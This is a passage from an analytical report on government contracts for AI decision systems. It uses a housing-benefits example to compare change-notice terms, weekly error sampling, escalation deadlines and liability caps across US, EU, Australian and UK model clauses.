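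The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wanted to limit the notice duties to what a supplier knows or can reasonably discover from information the developer discloses. That wording would give suppliers little reason to run the nightly test, because the developer would not have disclosed anything. A better limit would be what the supplier knows or could discover by reasonably testing its own system.

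The coalition's more promising idea was for GSA to negotiate terms with the leading model companies itself and publish a list of those it had accepted. GSA has far more bargaining power than a firm that sells claims software. If its government-wide deals with AI companies required notice of silent updates, every supplier further down the chain could pass those notices on.

Another objection is that the rule would produce too many notices. The June draft defined a material change as any modification that "could affect" the trustworthiness, security or operational integrity of the contract. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) replied that any software change could do that. Modern systems change hundreds or thousands of times a day, partly because automated tools adjust them as demand rises and falls. A contracting officer who received all these notices would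 not know the system well enough to pick out the dangerous changes.

ACT proposed to cover only changes *likely* to have such an effect, judged by the importance of the component and the degree of risk. But ACT's own examples included outages that began with a mistyped command and with a change to the text of an error message. The people responsible presumably thought these were harmless, so they would not have reported them under the proposed definition. The housing supplier probably thought its update was harmless too.

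The contract can avoid much of this argument by listing the components whose changes require notice. The supplier would then have to give notice whenever it changes the model, the routing, the instructions, the tools and data sources, or the companies that provide them, whatever effect the supplier expects. Adding a server to handle Monday's claims would not require notice. Neither would a harmful change to something outside the list, which is one reason to keep checking the system's decisions.

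ACT objected to secret tests too. The March draft let the government test the system with its own benchmarks and keep the data and methods secret. ACT accepted that suppliers might build a model to pass a known test, but argued that they also need a way to tell whether their product is good enough. It asked for a fixed, high-level description when the parties sign. The housing agency could easily provide this by telling the supplier what counts as a wrongful refusal and what the limit is, and keeping only the test claims secret.

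Suppliers could add that testing delays good updates as well as bad ones. Suppose a new model would halve wrongful refusals from 25 a week. Waiting 30 days for it would mean about 54 wrongful refusals that the agency could have avoided. This is a good reason to keep the test short, but not to skip it, because the housing update caused 450 extra wrongful refusals before anybody noticed.

### What to test before the switch

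Thirty days' notice is of little use to an agency if the new model isn't tested in that time. Zava recommends running the new model on the same cases as the current one and comparing acceptable answers, failed tasks, speed and cost. The supplier of the housing system could run both versions on the 2,500 claims from one recent week. The new model would refuse about 600 and the old one about 525, so the new model would refuse at least 75 claims that the old one approved. If there were exactly 75, caseworkers could recheck them in about 25 hours, at 20 minutes each, and would find that nearly all the refusals were wrongful.

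Comparing the two versions is much more efficient than testing the new one alone, because staff can focus on the claims where the answers differ. The comparison won't reveal errors that both versions make. Those errors matter for the accuracy limit, but they aren't a reason to prefer the old version.

The test has to use the whole system, including its instructions, routing and data sources. As Zava points out, a demonstration on a separate copy of the model wouldn't show how the service people use will behave. The final GSA clause gives the government the right to run automated tests on the system as set up for government users, and the supplier must make best efforts to provide the tools. The agency should try those tools during the pilot, before it depends on them.

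### Catching a change that nobody announced

Like the incident deadlines, the GSA clause's seven days start only when the supplier identifies the harmful change, so they don't help if nobody is testing. The agency can do its own testing by picking 300 of the 2,500 claims at random each week, having caseworkers reassess the refusals among them, and raising an alarm if eight or more were wrong. It would expect to find three wrong refusals in a normal week, when 1% of claims are wrongly refused, and 12 after the update, when 4% are.

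Chance moves the actual number up or down. If each claim has a probability *p* of being a wrongful refusal, the probability of finding exactly *k* in a sample of 300 is

C(300, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(300 − *k*),

where C(300, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* claims out of 300. Adding up the results for *k* = 0 to 7 gives the probability of no alarm. At 4%, that is about 8.5%, so the alarm goes off in the first week about 91% of the time. At 1%, the probability of no alarm is about 98.9%, so the false alarm rate is roughly 1% a week, or one false alarm every 20 months.

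The choice of eight is a compromise:

| Alarm at | Catches a rise to 4% in the first week | False alarms at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 wrongful refusals | 96% | About one every 7 months |
| 8 wrongful refusals | 91% | About one every 20 months |
| 9 wrongful refusals | 85% | About one every 5 years |

With the alarm set at eight, the agency would miss the update two weeks in a row less than 1% of the time. If staff finish each week's sample by the end of that week and the agency then stops the refusals, the update causes about 82 extra wrongful refusals on average, compared with 450.

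To find wrongful refusals, the agency only needs to review the refusals, which normally number about 63 in a sample of 300. At 20 minutes each, these take 21 hours, which is less than one full-time job. As with the accuracy sample, staff shouldn't know the system's answer, so the agency should mix some approvals in with the refusals.

The calculation assumes that caseworkers recognise every wrongful refusal they see. If they miss a quarter of them, a true rate of 4% looks like 3%, and the chance of an alarm in the first week falls to about 68%. By the end of the second week it is back to about 90%. The earlier test with planted errors would measure how often the agency's staff miss errors.

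Small rises are harder to catch. If the rate goes from 1% to 2%, the weekly alarm has about a one in four chance of going off in any given week, so the agency should also add up the results over several weeks. It can draw the 400 claims for the accuracy term from the same weekly samples, as long as staff also recheck the approvals among those 400.

The weekly sample also detects an update that adds equal numbers of wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. Such an update does not trigger the alarm on total refusals because the total stays the same.

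### A draft change term

The following term assumes the same caseload as the earlier ones.

> (1) The Annex lists each model in the System with its exact version, the routing rules, the system instructions, the tools and data sources, and the companies that provide them. (2) The Supplier must ask for the Buyer's written approval at least 30 days before it changes a listed item. If it learns that another company has changed or withdrawn a listed item, or plans to, it must tell the Buyer within two working days. (3) With each request, the Supplier must run both the current and the changed System on 2,500 recent claims that the Buyer selects, and send the Buyer every claim on which the decisions differ. (4) The Buyer must answer within ten working days of receiving the results. It may refuse only if the changed System makes at least ten more wrong refusals or ten more wrong approvals than the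 current one, or if the change would breach another term. If the Buyer does not answer, the change is not approved. (5) The Supplier may make an urgent security fix without approval, but must tell the Buyer the same day and send the results of the test in (3) within a week. (6) The Supplier must keep the current version running until the Buyer approves a replacement. If another company withdraws or changes that version first, the Supplier may use a replacement, but the Buyer's staff must decide every claim that the replacement would refuse. (7) Each week, the Buyer must recheck the refusals in a random sample of 300 decided claims. If eight or more were wrong, the parties must stop all refusals, and the Supplier must run the test in (3) against the last approved version if it is still available.

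If the housing supplier had followed this term, the agency would have seen at least 75 differences before the new model decided a real claim, and it could have refused the update. If the developer had changed the model without telling the supplier, the supplier might have had nothing to report, but the change would probably have shown up in the first week's sample.

The margin of ten claims prevents the agency from rejecting an update over a difference that could easily be due to chance. A supplier may still complain that the agency could use its approval right to avoid ever moving to a new version. The listed grounds for refusal and the ten-day deadline are meant to prevent this. But since silence isn't approval, a disorganised agency could hold up a good update for months. Treating silence as approval would be worse for claimants, because a faulty model could go live before anyone at the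 agency had checked the results.

Changes to the system instructions are the most likely to cause arguments, because suppliers may adjust them every few days and a 30-day wait for each adjustment would be excessive. The parties could agree that the supplier bundles adjustments into one monthly request, or that the agency approves small wording changes within two days if no more than a handful of decisions change in the test.

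## How a problem is escalated until someone must act

When the housing agency learns that eight refusals in the weekly sample were wrong, someone still has to decide what to do. Escalation brings a reported problem to people with the authority and the duty to act on it. A notification duty ends when the right person receives the notice, while escalation also obliges a named person to make a decision by a set time.

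The daily status updates in GSA's March draft show the difference between reporting a problem and requiring someone to act on it. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes the same daily updates in the June draft for data-handling incidents. The supplier would meet its duty to report even if a contracting officer read 30 of these updates and did nothing.

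In the housing case, a full path would have seven stages:

1. A caseworker or claimant doubts a decision.
2. A manager rates the severity of the problem.
3. The supplier confirms or disputes the fault.
4. The supplier proposes a plan to correct it.
5. A senior official accepts or rejects the plan.
6. If the repair fails, the agency keeps the system suspended or terminates the contract.
7. The agency informs regulators and the people affected.

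These stages can overlap. The agency can stop refusals on the day of the first complaint and write to claimants while the supplier is still looking for the cause.

### Severity when nothing is offline

Software support contracts usually rank problems by how much of the service is unavailable. A complete outage might require a reply within an hour, while a fault that still lets people work might wait for the next release. The faulty update left the housing system online, so a helpdesk that applied this scale correctly would treat the extra wrongful refusals as less urgent than a broken login page.

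The Digital Transformation Agency's cloud template covers issue management in clause 32.2 and rectification in clause 32.3. Both clauses are in the section on support and maintenance, so a buyer should check that the scale it uses there has a level for wrong decisions. The clause requiring the supplier to provide support is optional, but an agency that uses the system to decide claims should keep it.

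The European Commission's clauses for high-risk AI have no severity levels. Under Article 13, the supplier must correct every failure to conform "immediately", whether it is a typing error in the instructions or a fault that stops people getting housing support. Without an agreed scale, the supplier will in practice choose which failures to correct first.

A useful scale for the housing system would rate faults by how many people they affect, how badly they harm them, and whether the harm is continuing. It should also set separate deadlines for a reply, a temporary fix and a permanent repair, because otherwise a supplier can meet a one-hour response time with an automatic email.

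The manager who rates the problem also needs a quick way to tell a pattern from a few unrelated mistakes. Suppose caseworkers recheck 60 recent refusals, chosen at random. This takes about 20 hours, so three caseworkers could finish it in a day. They would expect to find about three wrong refusals normally and ten after the update. If seven or more count as a pattern, the check has about a nine in ten chance of detecting the rise in errors after the update, and about a one in forty chance of a false alarm.

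### Plans to correct the fault

Clause 34 of the Australian template requires the supplier to provide and carry out a "Cure Plan" when there is a "Performance Issue". The agency should make sure that "Performance Issue" includes exceeding a limit on wrongful refusals. If the term covers only slow or unavailable service, the caseworker's complaint may remain an ordinary support ticket.

Clause 27 of the same template requires the supplier to tell the buyer about "Significant Events". The Australian government's standard wording uses this term mainly for adverse findings about a supplier by courts and other official bodies, and for similar matters that could damage its fitness or reputation. A tribunal's criticism of the supplier might qualify, but many claimants would have waited months by the time the tribunal made it.

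The UK's Model Services Contract gives the supplier three working days to report a notifiable default, then normally ten more to send a draft rectification plan with the root cause, the effects, and the steps and dates for fixing the problem. If the buyer reasonably rejects the draft, the supplier normally has five working days to revise it. That makes 18 working days, not counting the buyer's time reading the drafts. If the system kept refusing claims throughout, it would wrongly refuse about 270 more households.

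The buyer can terminate if the supplier sends no plan, if the revised plan is still unacceptable, or if the same failure recurs from the same cause within a set period. The last ground suits AI well, because a developer's next version can bring back a fault that the supplier has already repaired. The Crown Commercial Service's framework terms let the buyer terminate sooner, because it can ask for a plan after any default and, if it rejects that plan, terminate without asking for another.

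Suppliers have good reasons to want this process. A hurried repair can introduce a new fault, and a supplier that rents its model may need days to get an answer from the developer. But writing a plan doesn't help anyone waiting for housing support, and a supplier can delay by sending one weak draft after another. The agency should therefore stop the refusals before it asks for a plan, and accept no more than one revision.

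### From a warning to termination

In the EU clauses, the repair deadline comes from an audit report. Under Article 20, the supplier must give the auditors information, access to its premises and interviews with its staff. If the supplier misses the repair deadline, it is in default "by operation of law", so the agency doesn't have to send another formal warning. Default does not end the contract, and the clauses have no article on termination, so the agency's next steps depend on the main agreement and national law.

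The wording of Article 20 leaves the supplier a possible defence. The duty to repair arises if the supplier fails to comply with its obligations "under this article", which is about audits. A supplier that cooperated fully with the auditors could argue that its wrongful refusals fall under Article 8 and so cannot put it in default under Article 20. The buyer has the better argument, because the report covers compliance with the whole agreement and the article later mentions "defects". Changing the phrase to "under the Agreement" before signing would be easier than arguing the point later.

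Article 20 also allows only one audit per calendar year, plus audits related to substantial modifications. If the agency had already held that year's audit before the update, and the supplier denied that the update was a substantial modification, the agency might have to wait until the next year to audit the update. Under the same article, it could still demand at any time all the information needed to demonstrate compliance.

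GSA's March draft covered the early stages with a channel for concerns that officials had not classified as incidents. A caseworker could have used it to report three misread payslips without first proving that they met a legal definition. Will does not mention this channel in the final clause. If the signed contract lacks it, the agency should add it to the order, with a deadline and the name of the person who must answer.

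The March draft also allowed suspension or termination for cause, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). In June, GSA added the written notice and the chance to repair that Crowell & Moring described. ACT asked for a defined and reasonable repair period. A traditional federal "cure notice" gives the supplier ten days. In the housing case, a ten-day repair period would allow about 107 more wrongful refusals, and a 30-day period about 321.

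Those figures apply only if the system keeps refusing claims, so they don't necessarily justify a very short repair period. The agency can use its power to suspend the system on the first day, which protects claimants and still gives the supplier a month to repair the model. The agency should check whether the final clause kept the June steps, and add the number of days if the clause doesn't state it.

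Termination is also a weaker threat than it seems, because an agency that ends the contract without a replacement needs about 24 people to decide its claims by hand, and the supplier knows this. Clause 19.1 of the Australian template lets the agency end the contract or reduce its scope for convenience, which means without having to prove fault. The agency might use it to stop the system from refusing claims while still letting it approve them.

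Publicity can also put pressure on a supplier. The EU clauses let the buyer publish the conclusions of an audit. UK law generally requires public buyers to publish a notice when a supplier's breach leads to termination, or when a supplier fails to improve after a proper opportunity to do so. Other agencies that use the same supplier can then check their own systems.

### Caseworkers, claimants and the developer

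The escalation procedures in these texts mostly involve the buyer's contract manager and the supplier. A caseworker who notices the misread payslips may not know who the contract manager is. The Australian template provides for a representative on each side, which helps once the complaint has reached the right office, but the agency has to tell its own staff how to send it there.

Claimants can usually appeal or complain themselves. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to tell people how to challenge a decision. The EU AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority and, for many high-risk systems, ask the public body to explain a decision that significantly affects them. But an official who handles an appeal normally corrects that one decision and closes the file, so ten officials could each correct a misread payslip without learning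 about the other nine.

The agency can find the pattern by recording the type of error in each appeal and counting how many appeals report the same type. If one in ten of the 75 extra households each week complained, the agency would receive about seven or eight complaints a week about the same fault. Once these complaints started arriving, it would have about a 98% chance of receiving at least three in any one week.

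The person who can repair the model may work for the developer, with whom the agency has no contract. None of the four core texts clearly gives the buyer a named contact at the developer. However, the EU clauses require the technical documentation to describe any pre-trained systems from third parties and the licence or other contract behind them, so the agency can find out whether the supplier has a right to urgent support or can only submit a web form. The supplier's quality management documents must also set out the responsibilities of its managers and staff, so the agency can identify who has the authority to withdraw a faulty version.

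### Reopening past decisions

Repairing the model doesn't change a refusal that a household has received. The duty to correct in Article 13 of the EU clauses applies to the system, and a rectification plan normally aims to restore the service. An agency could therefore close the incident with every past refusal still in place. Benefits law may require the agency to reconsider decisions it knows are wrong, but the contract should require the supplier to help find them.

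Article 14 of the EU clauses, which is optional, requires the supplier to help the buyer explain the system's role in a decision to the person affected, and to provide the technical information behind the explanation. The buyer may share that information with the claimant, which prevents a dispute over the supplier's trade secrets. But these duties apply only if the buyer asks, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to tell claimants that something went wrong.

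The agency also has to decide when to write to the people the faulty model refused. If it waits until caseworkers have rechecked each file, every letter can give a definite answer. If it writes to everyone immediately, about five in six will learn later that the refusal was correct, some after weeks of hoping. An early letter is still better for housing claims, because a household facing eviction can show it to the landlord. The letter should say that the agency is checking the decision, that the household doesn't need to apply again, what happens to the appeal deadline, and whom to call if the household may lose its home.

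### The housing case under the EU clauses

Suppose the agency signed the EU clauses and wrote a 2% limit on wrongful refusals into Annex G, but did not agree on an escalation procedure. The supplier installs the faulty update on Monday 4 January 2027.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Extra wrongful refusals so far |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | A caseworker finds three misread payslips and tells a team leader | 450 |
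| 22 February | The team leader finds the contract manager, who writes to the supplier | 525 |
| 1 March | The supplier's helpdesk replies that the system is running normally | 600 |
| 8 March | The head of benefits orders an audit and has caseworkers take over all refusals | 675 |
| 22 March | The audit report finds a 4% rate and allows two weeks for repairs | 675 |
| 5 April | The supplier installs a corrected model; caseworkers turn to past refusals | 675 |
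| 2 June | Caseworkers correct the last wrongful refusal | 675 |

The three-week delay between the complaint and the head of benefits' decision led to 225 more wrongful refusals. The supplier was arguably in breach of Article 13 from 22 February, when it had reason to look for a fault but didn't. Nobody at the agency missed a contractual deadline, because the clauses set none for them. The supplier also met the audit deadline, so it never went into default.

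By 8 March the system had refused 5,400 claims under the new model, 900 of them wrongly. The old model would have been expected to get 225 of those 900 wrong too, and those households are also owed help. Reviewing all 5,400 files at 20 minutes each takes 1,800 hours, or nearly nine weeks for six caseworkers. Each wrongly refused household waits about three months for a correction if the caseworkers start with the oldest refusals, but some of those refused in January wait about five months if they start with the newest.

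### An escalation table for the contract

United States federal law offers a useful model for handling claims that get no response. When a supplier submits a claim of up to $100,000 and asks for a decision, the contracting officer has 60 days to decide. If the officer misses the deadline, the law treats the claim as denied, and the supplier can appeal. The table below likewise sets a consequence for a missed deadline at every step.

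With this table, the caseworker's complaint on 15 February would lead to a recheck of 60 refusals by the next evening. The recheck would probably find at least seven errors, and the manager would stop refusals that night, after about 480 extra wrongful refusals instead of 675. If the agency could assign six more caseworkers to past decisions from 23 February, they would finish around 7 April, eight weeks earlier. The agency could keep its own duties in an internal instruction if its lawyers prefer, but the supplier's duties must be in the contract.

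The table uses four severity levels:

- **Critical:** an intruder may have altered the System, or stopping refusals would not contain the harm.
- **High:** one fault has probably caused ten or more wrong decisions; the System has refused more than 585 claims in a week; or staff have found eight wrong refusals in the weekly sample of 300 claims, or seven in a recheck of 60 refusals.
- **Medium:** staff or claimants have raised three doubts of the same kind within ten working days.
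- **Low:** any other doubt about a decision. At every level, staff must recheck the same day any refusal that could cost someone their home.

| Step | Who must act | What they must do | Deadline | If they miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Caseworker or complaints officer | Log the claim and the type of error | Same day | The claimant may log it through the complaints line |
| Severity | Buyer's duty manager | Set the level; if Medium, have staff recheck 60 recent refusals | 4 working hours; 2 working days for the recheck | The level becomes High |
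| Stop | Buyer's duty manager | High: stop all refusals. Critical: stop the whole System | 1 hour after setting the level | The Supplier's duty engineer must do it |
| Response | Supplier's duty engineer | Confirm the fault or dispute it with evidence; list the affected claims; contact the model's developer | 1 working day if High or Critical; otherwise 3 | The Buyer's findings stand |
| Plan | Supplier's service director | State the cause, the repair, the test and the finish date | 5 working days after the response | The plan counts as rejected |
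| Decision | Buyer's head of benefits | Accept the plan, or reject it with reasons and allow one revision within 3 working days | 2 working days after each draft | Any stop continues, and the chief executive must decide within 2 more days |
| Repair | Supplier's service director | Repair the fault or restore the last approved version, and pass the Buyer's test | 20 working days after the stop, or the plan's date if there was no stop | The Buyer may terminate |
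| Past decisions | Buyer's appeals manager | Recheck the affected refusals, oldest first, and correct the wrong ones | Start within 5 working days of finding a pattern; finish within 8 weeks | The head of benefits must assign more staff |
| Notice | Buyer's head of benefits | Write to everyone whose refusal is under review, and inform any regulator the law requires | 10 working days after finding a pattern, or sooner if the law requires | The chief executive must send the notices within 2 more days |

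## Who pays when the system is wrong

The housing agency has to pay to correct past decisions before it knows whether the supplier will reimburse any of the money. Suppose the 450 extra wrongful refusals cost an average of $3,000 each to correct, or $1.35 million in all. About $500 of the $3,000 is for staff time on rechecks, letters and appeals, $1,500 is for emergency housing and $1,000 is for compensation. The unpaid housing support isn't part of the loss, because the agency owed that money anyway.

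### The household's claim and the agency's claim

A household that the system wrongly refused has a claim against the agency. Benefits law requires the agency to support eligible households, and the agency can't transfer that duty to a company by contract. The household never signed the contract, so a limit on what the supplier owes the agency doesn't reduce what the agency owes the household. Under EU data protection law, the agency is normally the "controller" of claimants' personal data, so a claimant can also demand compensation from it for an infringement, and the agency may then recover the supplier's share from the supplier.

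This doesn't guarantee that the household gets compensation. In many countries, a successful appeal brings the unpaid benefit and little else. Australia has a scheme to compensate people who lose money through defective federal administration, but payment is discretionary. If a family loses its tenancy and nobody has to compensate it, the family bears the loss, and the agency won't include that loss in any claim against the supplier.

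Several kinds of contract term determine how much the agency can recover:

- A **warranty** is a promise about the quality of the system, such as a limit of 2% on wrongful refusals.
- **Damages** are the money a party owes for losses caused by its breach of contract.
- An **indemnity** is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims. Some indemnities also cover the other party's own costs.
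- An **exclusion of indirect loss** rules out losses that are too far removed from the breach. Countries draw this line in different places.
- A **liability cap** is the most one party can be made to pay the other under the contract.
- **Insurance** pays the supplier's liability up to the policy limit, unless the policy excludes it.

An agency that proves a breach must still show that the breach caused the loss, that no exclusion applies and that the amount is below the cap. The supplier or its insurer must also be able to pay.

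### The EU indemnity

Article 18 of the European Commission's high-risk clauses requires the supplier to indemnify the buyer against claims by third parties, including supervisory authorities. The claims must result from the buyer's use of the system and concern intellectual property rights, data protection rights "or equivalent rights". A photographer whose pictures the developer used without permission could bring such a claim. Article 18 doesn't cover the buyer's own cost of rechecking refusals, because that isn't a third-party claim.

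EU data protection law requires accurate personal data and restricts important decisions made entirely by machine. A household could argue that the system recorded its income wrongly and then refused it housing support without meaningful human involvement. If that is an infringement, Article 18 covers the household's claim and might cover the $450,000 that the agency pays in compensation. The agency could try to bring every wrongful refusal under Article 18 by calling the right to housing support an "equivalent right". That argument is weaker, because the phrase follows two specific kinds of right and a court would probably read it as covering similar ones.

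Article 18 also gives the agency an incentive to wait for claims before paying compensation. It covers "claims brought by third parties", so a supplier could refuse to reimburse compensation that the agency offered before anyone had claimed it. An agency that writes to every household and pays promptly might therefore recover less than one that waits. The parties can prevent this by extending the article to cover payments that the agency makes to settle a likely claim.

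The buyer must in turn indemnify the supplier against claims over rights infringed by the use of the buyer's data sets. The clauses define data sets as data used to develop the system, so this probably wouldn't include a payslip that a claimant submits for a decision. But if the agency had no legal basis for handing over 50,000 old claim files to train the system, it could owe the supplier an indemnity.

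The EU clauses leave damages, caps and insurance to the main agreement and national law. Under Article 21, the supplier can't charge extra for work the clauses require, including repairing the model, unless the parties agree otherwise. The agency pays for any outside auditor. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for helping with the audit, unless the audit finds that the supplier failed to meet its obligations.

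### The Australian default

Clause 12 of the Digital Transformation Agency's cloud template gives the buyer much more protection. The supplier must indemnify the buyer for any cost or liability that arises from the supplier's breach or negligence, including staff time. The buyer can therefore claim the cost of rechecks and emergency housing without waiting for a household to sue.

The template excludes lost profits, damage to reputation, financing costs and punitive damages, but not indirect loss in general, so nearly all of the $1.35 million remains recoverable in principle. The default cap is three times the total contract price, or $24 million for a four-year housing contract worth $8 million. The parties can set a different cap in Item 33 of the contract details. If an official accepted the supplier's suggestion of one year's fees, the cap would fall to $2 million, which would still cover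 this loss.

Neither the cap nor the exclusions apply to liability for personal injury, damage to tangible property, intellectual property infringement, or breaches of confidentiality, security or privacy. They also don't apply to liability relating to "any breach of any statute". Since wrongly refusing housing support breaches benefits law, the agency could argue that the cap never applies to wrongful refusals. The supplier would answer that the agency made the decision and so committed the breach. The argument matters little at $1.35 million but could matter a lot if Item 33 set a low cap.

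The agency's own fault is more likely to reduce the payment. The indemnity falls in proportion to the agency's contribution to the loss, and the agency failed to notice a fourfold rise in wrongful refusals for six weeks. If a court put the agency's share at 30%, the agency would recover $945,000. Each party must also make reasonable efforts to limit its losses, so an agency that knew the system was faulty and let it keep refusing claims would recover less.

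By contrast, under the template the supplier stays responsible for the system even if the agency approved the model, so it can't cite that approval to reduce its liability. Without that rule, an agency that carefully tested an update but missed a fault could be worse off than one that never tested it.

Clause 12.6 also helps the agency when the developer caused the fault. Some Australian laws divide liability among everyone responsible, so that each party pays only its own share. The clause excludes those laws as far as the law allows. The agency can then recover the whole amount from the supplier, which has to pursue the developer itself. But if the supplier belongs to a statutory scheme that limits what members of certain professions must pay, clause 12.2 applies that limit.

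The template also lets the buyer withhold disputed amounts and adjust past payments if the service did not comply with the contract. Withholding money is quicker than suing for it, but six weeks of the housing system cost about $231,000, so even a full refund for those weeks would cover only 17% of the loss.

### The American cap on removal costs

The US clause first imposed liability as a penalty for biased or untruthful AI. GSA's March draft made the supplier liable for "reasonable decommissioning costs" if an agency terminated the contract for cause because the supplier had not complied with the draft's "Unbiased AI Principles", which required truthful answers as well as political neutrality. The draft did not cap these costs or give the supplier a chance to fix the problem first.

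In June, GSA made this liability depend on the same written notice and chance to repair as termination for cause. Crowell & Moring reported that the government also had to give the supplier enough information to understand and respond to the finding. The June draft introduced a cap on the liability, and Will reports that the final clause sets it at 25% of the affected task or delivery order.

If the housing agency orders one year of service for $2 million, the cap is $500,000, but it rises to $2 million if a single order covers four years. How the parties divide the purchase into orders may therefore change the supplier's maximum liability.

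Raising the cap would not cover the cost of wrongly refusing the 450 households, because the cap applies to decommissioning costs. Decommissioning means removing the system, which might include disconnecting it from the agency's databases, exporting its records and deleting the supplier's copies. Suppose this costs $700,000. The supplier pays $500,000, and the agency pays the remaining $200,000 plus the whole $1.35 million for the wrongful refusals. If the supplier repairs the model and the agency keeps it, there are no removal costs, so the supplier owes nothing under this part of the clause.

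Other losses fall under the general federal terms for commercial purchases, in clause 52.212-4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation and GSA's version of it. The supplier warrants that its product is fit for the purpose the contract describes. If a service doesn't conform to the contract, the government can require the supplier to perform it again at no extra cost. The housing supplier might have to run all 3,600 refusals through the repaired model, which would help caseworkers find the wrongful ones. If repeating the service would not correct the defect, the government can seek a price reduction.

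The same terms exclude the supplier's liability for "consequential damages" from defects in items the government has accepted, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. Emergency housing and compensation would probably count as consequential, because they result from what the agency did with the faulty decisions, and some of the staff time might count too. An agency that relies on the general terms could get only a price reduction, perhaps as much as the $231,000 it paid for the six weeks.

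The exception for express warranties gives the agency a way around this. Its order can include a warranty on the rate of wrongful refusals and list the costs that the supplier must pay if the rate exceeds the limit. Removal costs have their own cap, and the agency should state that this cap doesn't limit payments under the warranty. Otherwise the supplier could argue that the $500,000 cap was meant to cover everything.

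### British caps and developers' standard terms

The Crown Commercial Service's standard framework terms cap each party's yearly liability under an agency's order at £5 million or 150% of the estimated yearly charges, whichever is greater, unless the order sets another figure. At $1.30 to the pound, £5 million is $6.5 million, nearly five times the housing loss.

These terms exclude indirect losses, but English courts have traditionally read that phrase narrowly. Since *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), they have distinguished between losses that arise naturally from a breach and losses that depend on special circumstances the parties knew about. If a system wrongly rejects housing claims, the cost of correcting those decisions arises naturally. The agency would therefore have a better chance of recovering it in England than under the American terms, even though both exclude similar-sounding losses.

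The framework terms also exclude lost savings, whether direct or indirect. If an agency bought the system to reduce staff costs, the supplier could argue that the cost of extra caseworkers is a lost saving. The Model Services Contract avoids most of this dispute by listing losses that the buyer can recover, including extra administrative costs, staff time spent dealing with a default and compensation paid to third parties. The housing agency could copy that list into a smaller contract.

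The supplier may not be able to recover these sums from the developer. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Services Agreement and Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service generally limited the developer's liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, and both excluded indirect losses. Their indemnities protected customers mainly against intellectual property claims, so they don't help with errors such as a misread payslip.

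If the housing supplier pays the developer $100,000 a year for the model, it might owe the agency $1.35 million and recover at most $100,000. It may recover nothing, since the developer also warns customers in its terms that outputs can be wrong. The supplier has to pay the other $1.25 million itself, insure against it or persuade the agency to accept a lower cap.

The table assumes a four-year contract with yearly orders of $2 million, and that the agency has proved a breach.

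| Text | Default cap | What the agency could recover of the $1.35 million |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk clauses | None; the main agreement may set one | Up to $450,000 if households bring data protection claims; the rest depends on the main agreement |
| Australian cloud template | $24 million | Up to the full amount, less a share for the agency's own fault |
| GSA final clause | $500,000, for removal costs only | Nothing |
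| General US federal terms | No overall figure, but consequential damages are excluded | Perhaps a price reduction of up to $231,000, unless an express warranty covers more |
| UK framework terms | $6.5 million a year | Most or all of it, if the losses are direct and are not lost savings |

### What the Product Liability Directive adds

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without requiring the injured person to prove negligence, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person can sue the company that made the system and, if a defective component caused the harm, the component's maker, which could be the developer of the model. They do not need a contract with either company, and the manufacturer cannot use a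 contract to limit its liability to them.

The Directive also makes cases easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company does not. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link, provided the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A manufacturer can remain liable for a defect that appears in a later software update under its control. These rules would help a claimant who does not know how the new model read a payslip.

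But the Directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, or discrimination and breaches of privacy by themselves. A household that missed three months of housing support and borrowed money to pay the rent would therefore have no claim under it.

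A claimant who developed severe depression after an eviction might have a claim against the supplier. They would have to show that the system lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that its wrongful refusal caused the illness. The supplier would point to the landlord's decision to evict and the agency's failure to correct the refusal. It is unclear whether courts will regard an administrative decision system as unsafe, because the harm comes from what people do after reading its output.

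If the agency's system was already in use before 9 December 2026, the old product liability rules normally still apply. Under the new Directive's recitals, a product counts as new if an update substantially modifies it, but the test is the Directive's own definition of substantial modification, not the one in the model clauses. The faulty update of January 2027 wouldn't necessarily meet it.

The agency can't use the Directive to claim its own costs, because only natural persons have a right to compensation under it. At most, the agency might take over an injured person's right after compensating them, if national law or a contract allows this. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people prove fault in other claims over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. For most of the 450 households, the main remedy is still an appeal against the agency's decision.

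### What the Australian government got back from Deloitte

In 2025, the Australian government received a partial refund for a consultant's report that contained AI-generated errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report, Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed references to works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment about Robodebt, an earlier scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients.

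Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed that it had used a generative AI model for part of the work. It agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, reportedly a little under A$100,000. The department kept the report and said that its substance and recommendations had not changed.

The parties agreed on this refund, so no court decided whether Deloitte had breached the contract or how much the errors had cost. The amount depended on the size of the last instalment in the payment schedule rather than on the errors. Most of the public harm was damage to trust in the review, and the current Australian cloud template excludes liability for damage to reputation.

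The case is a poor guide to what an agency could recover for wrong decisions about people. A faulty report can be corrected and republished, and a partial refund may be fair compensation for the inconvenience. In the housing case, the loss over six weeks is almost six times the fee for that period. An agency whose only practical remedy is to withhold the next payment would recover far less than the loss.

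### Should the party best able to prevent the error pay?

Scholars of law and economics often argue that the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider" in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Making that party pay gives it a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

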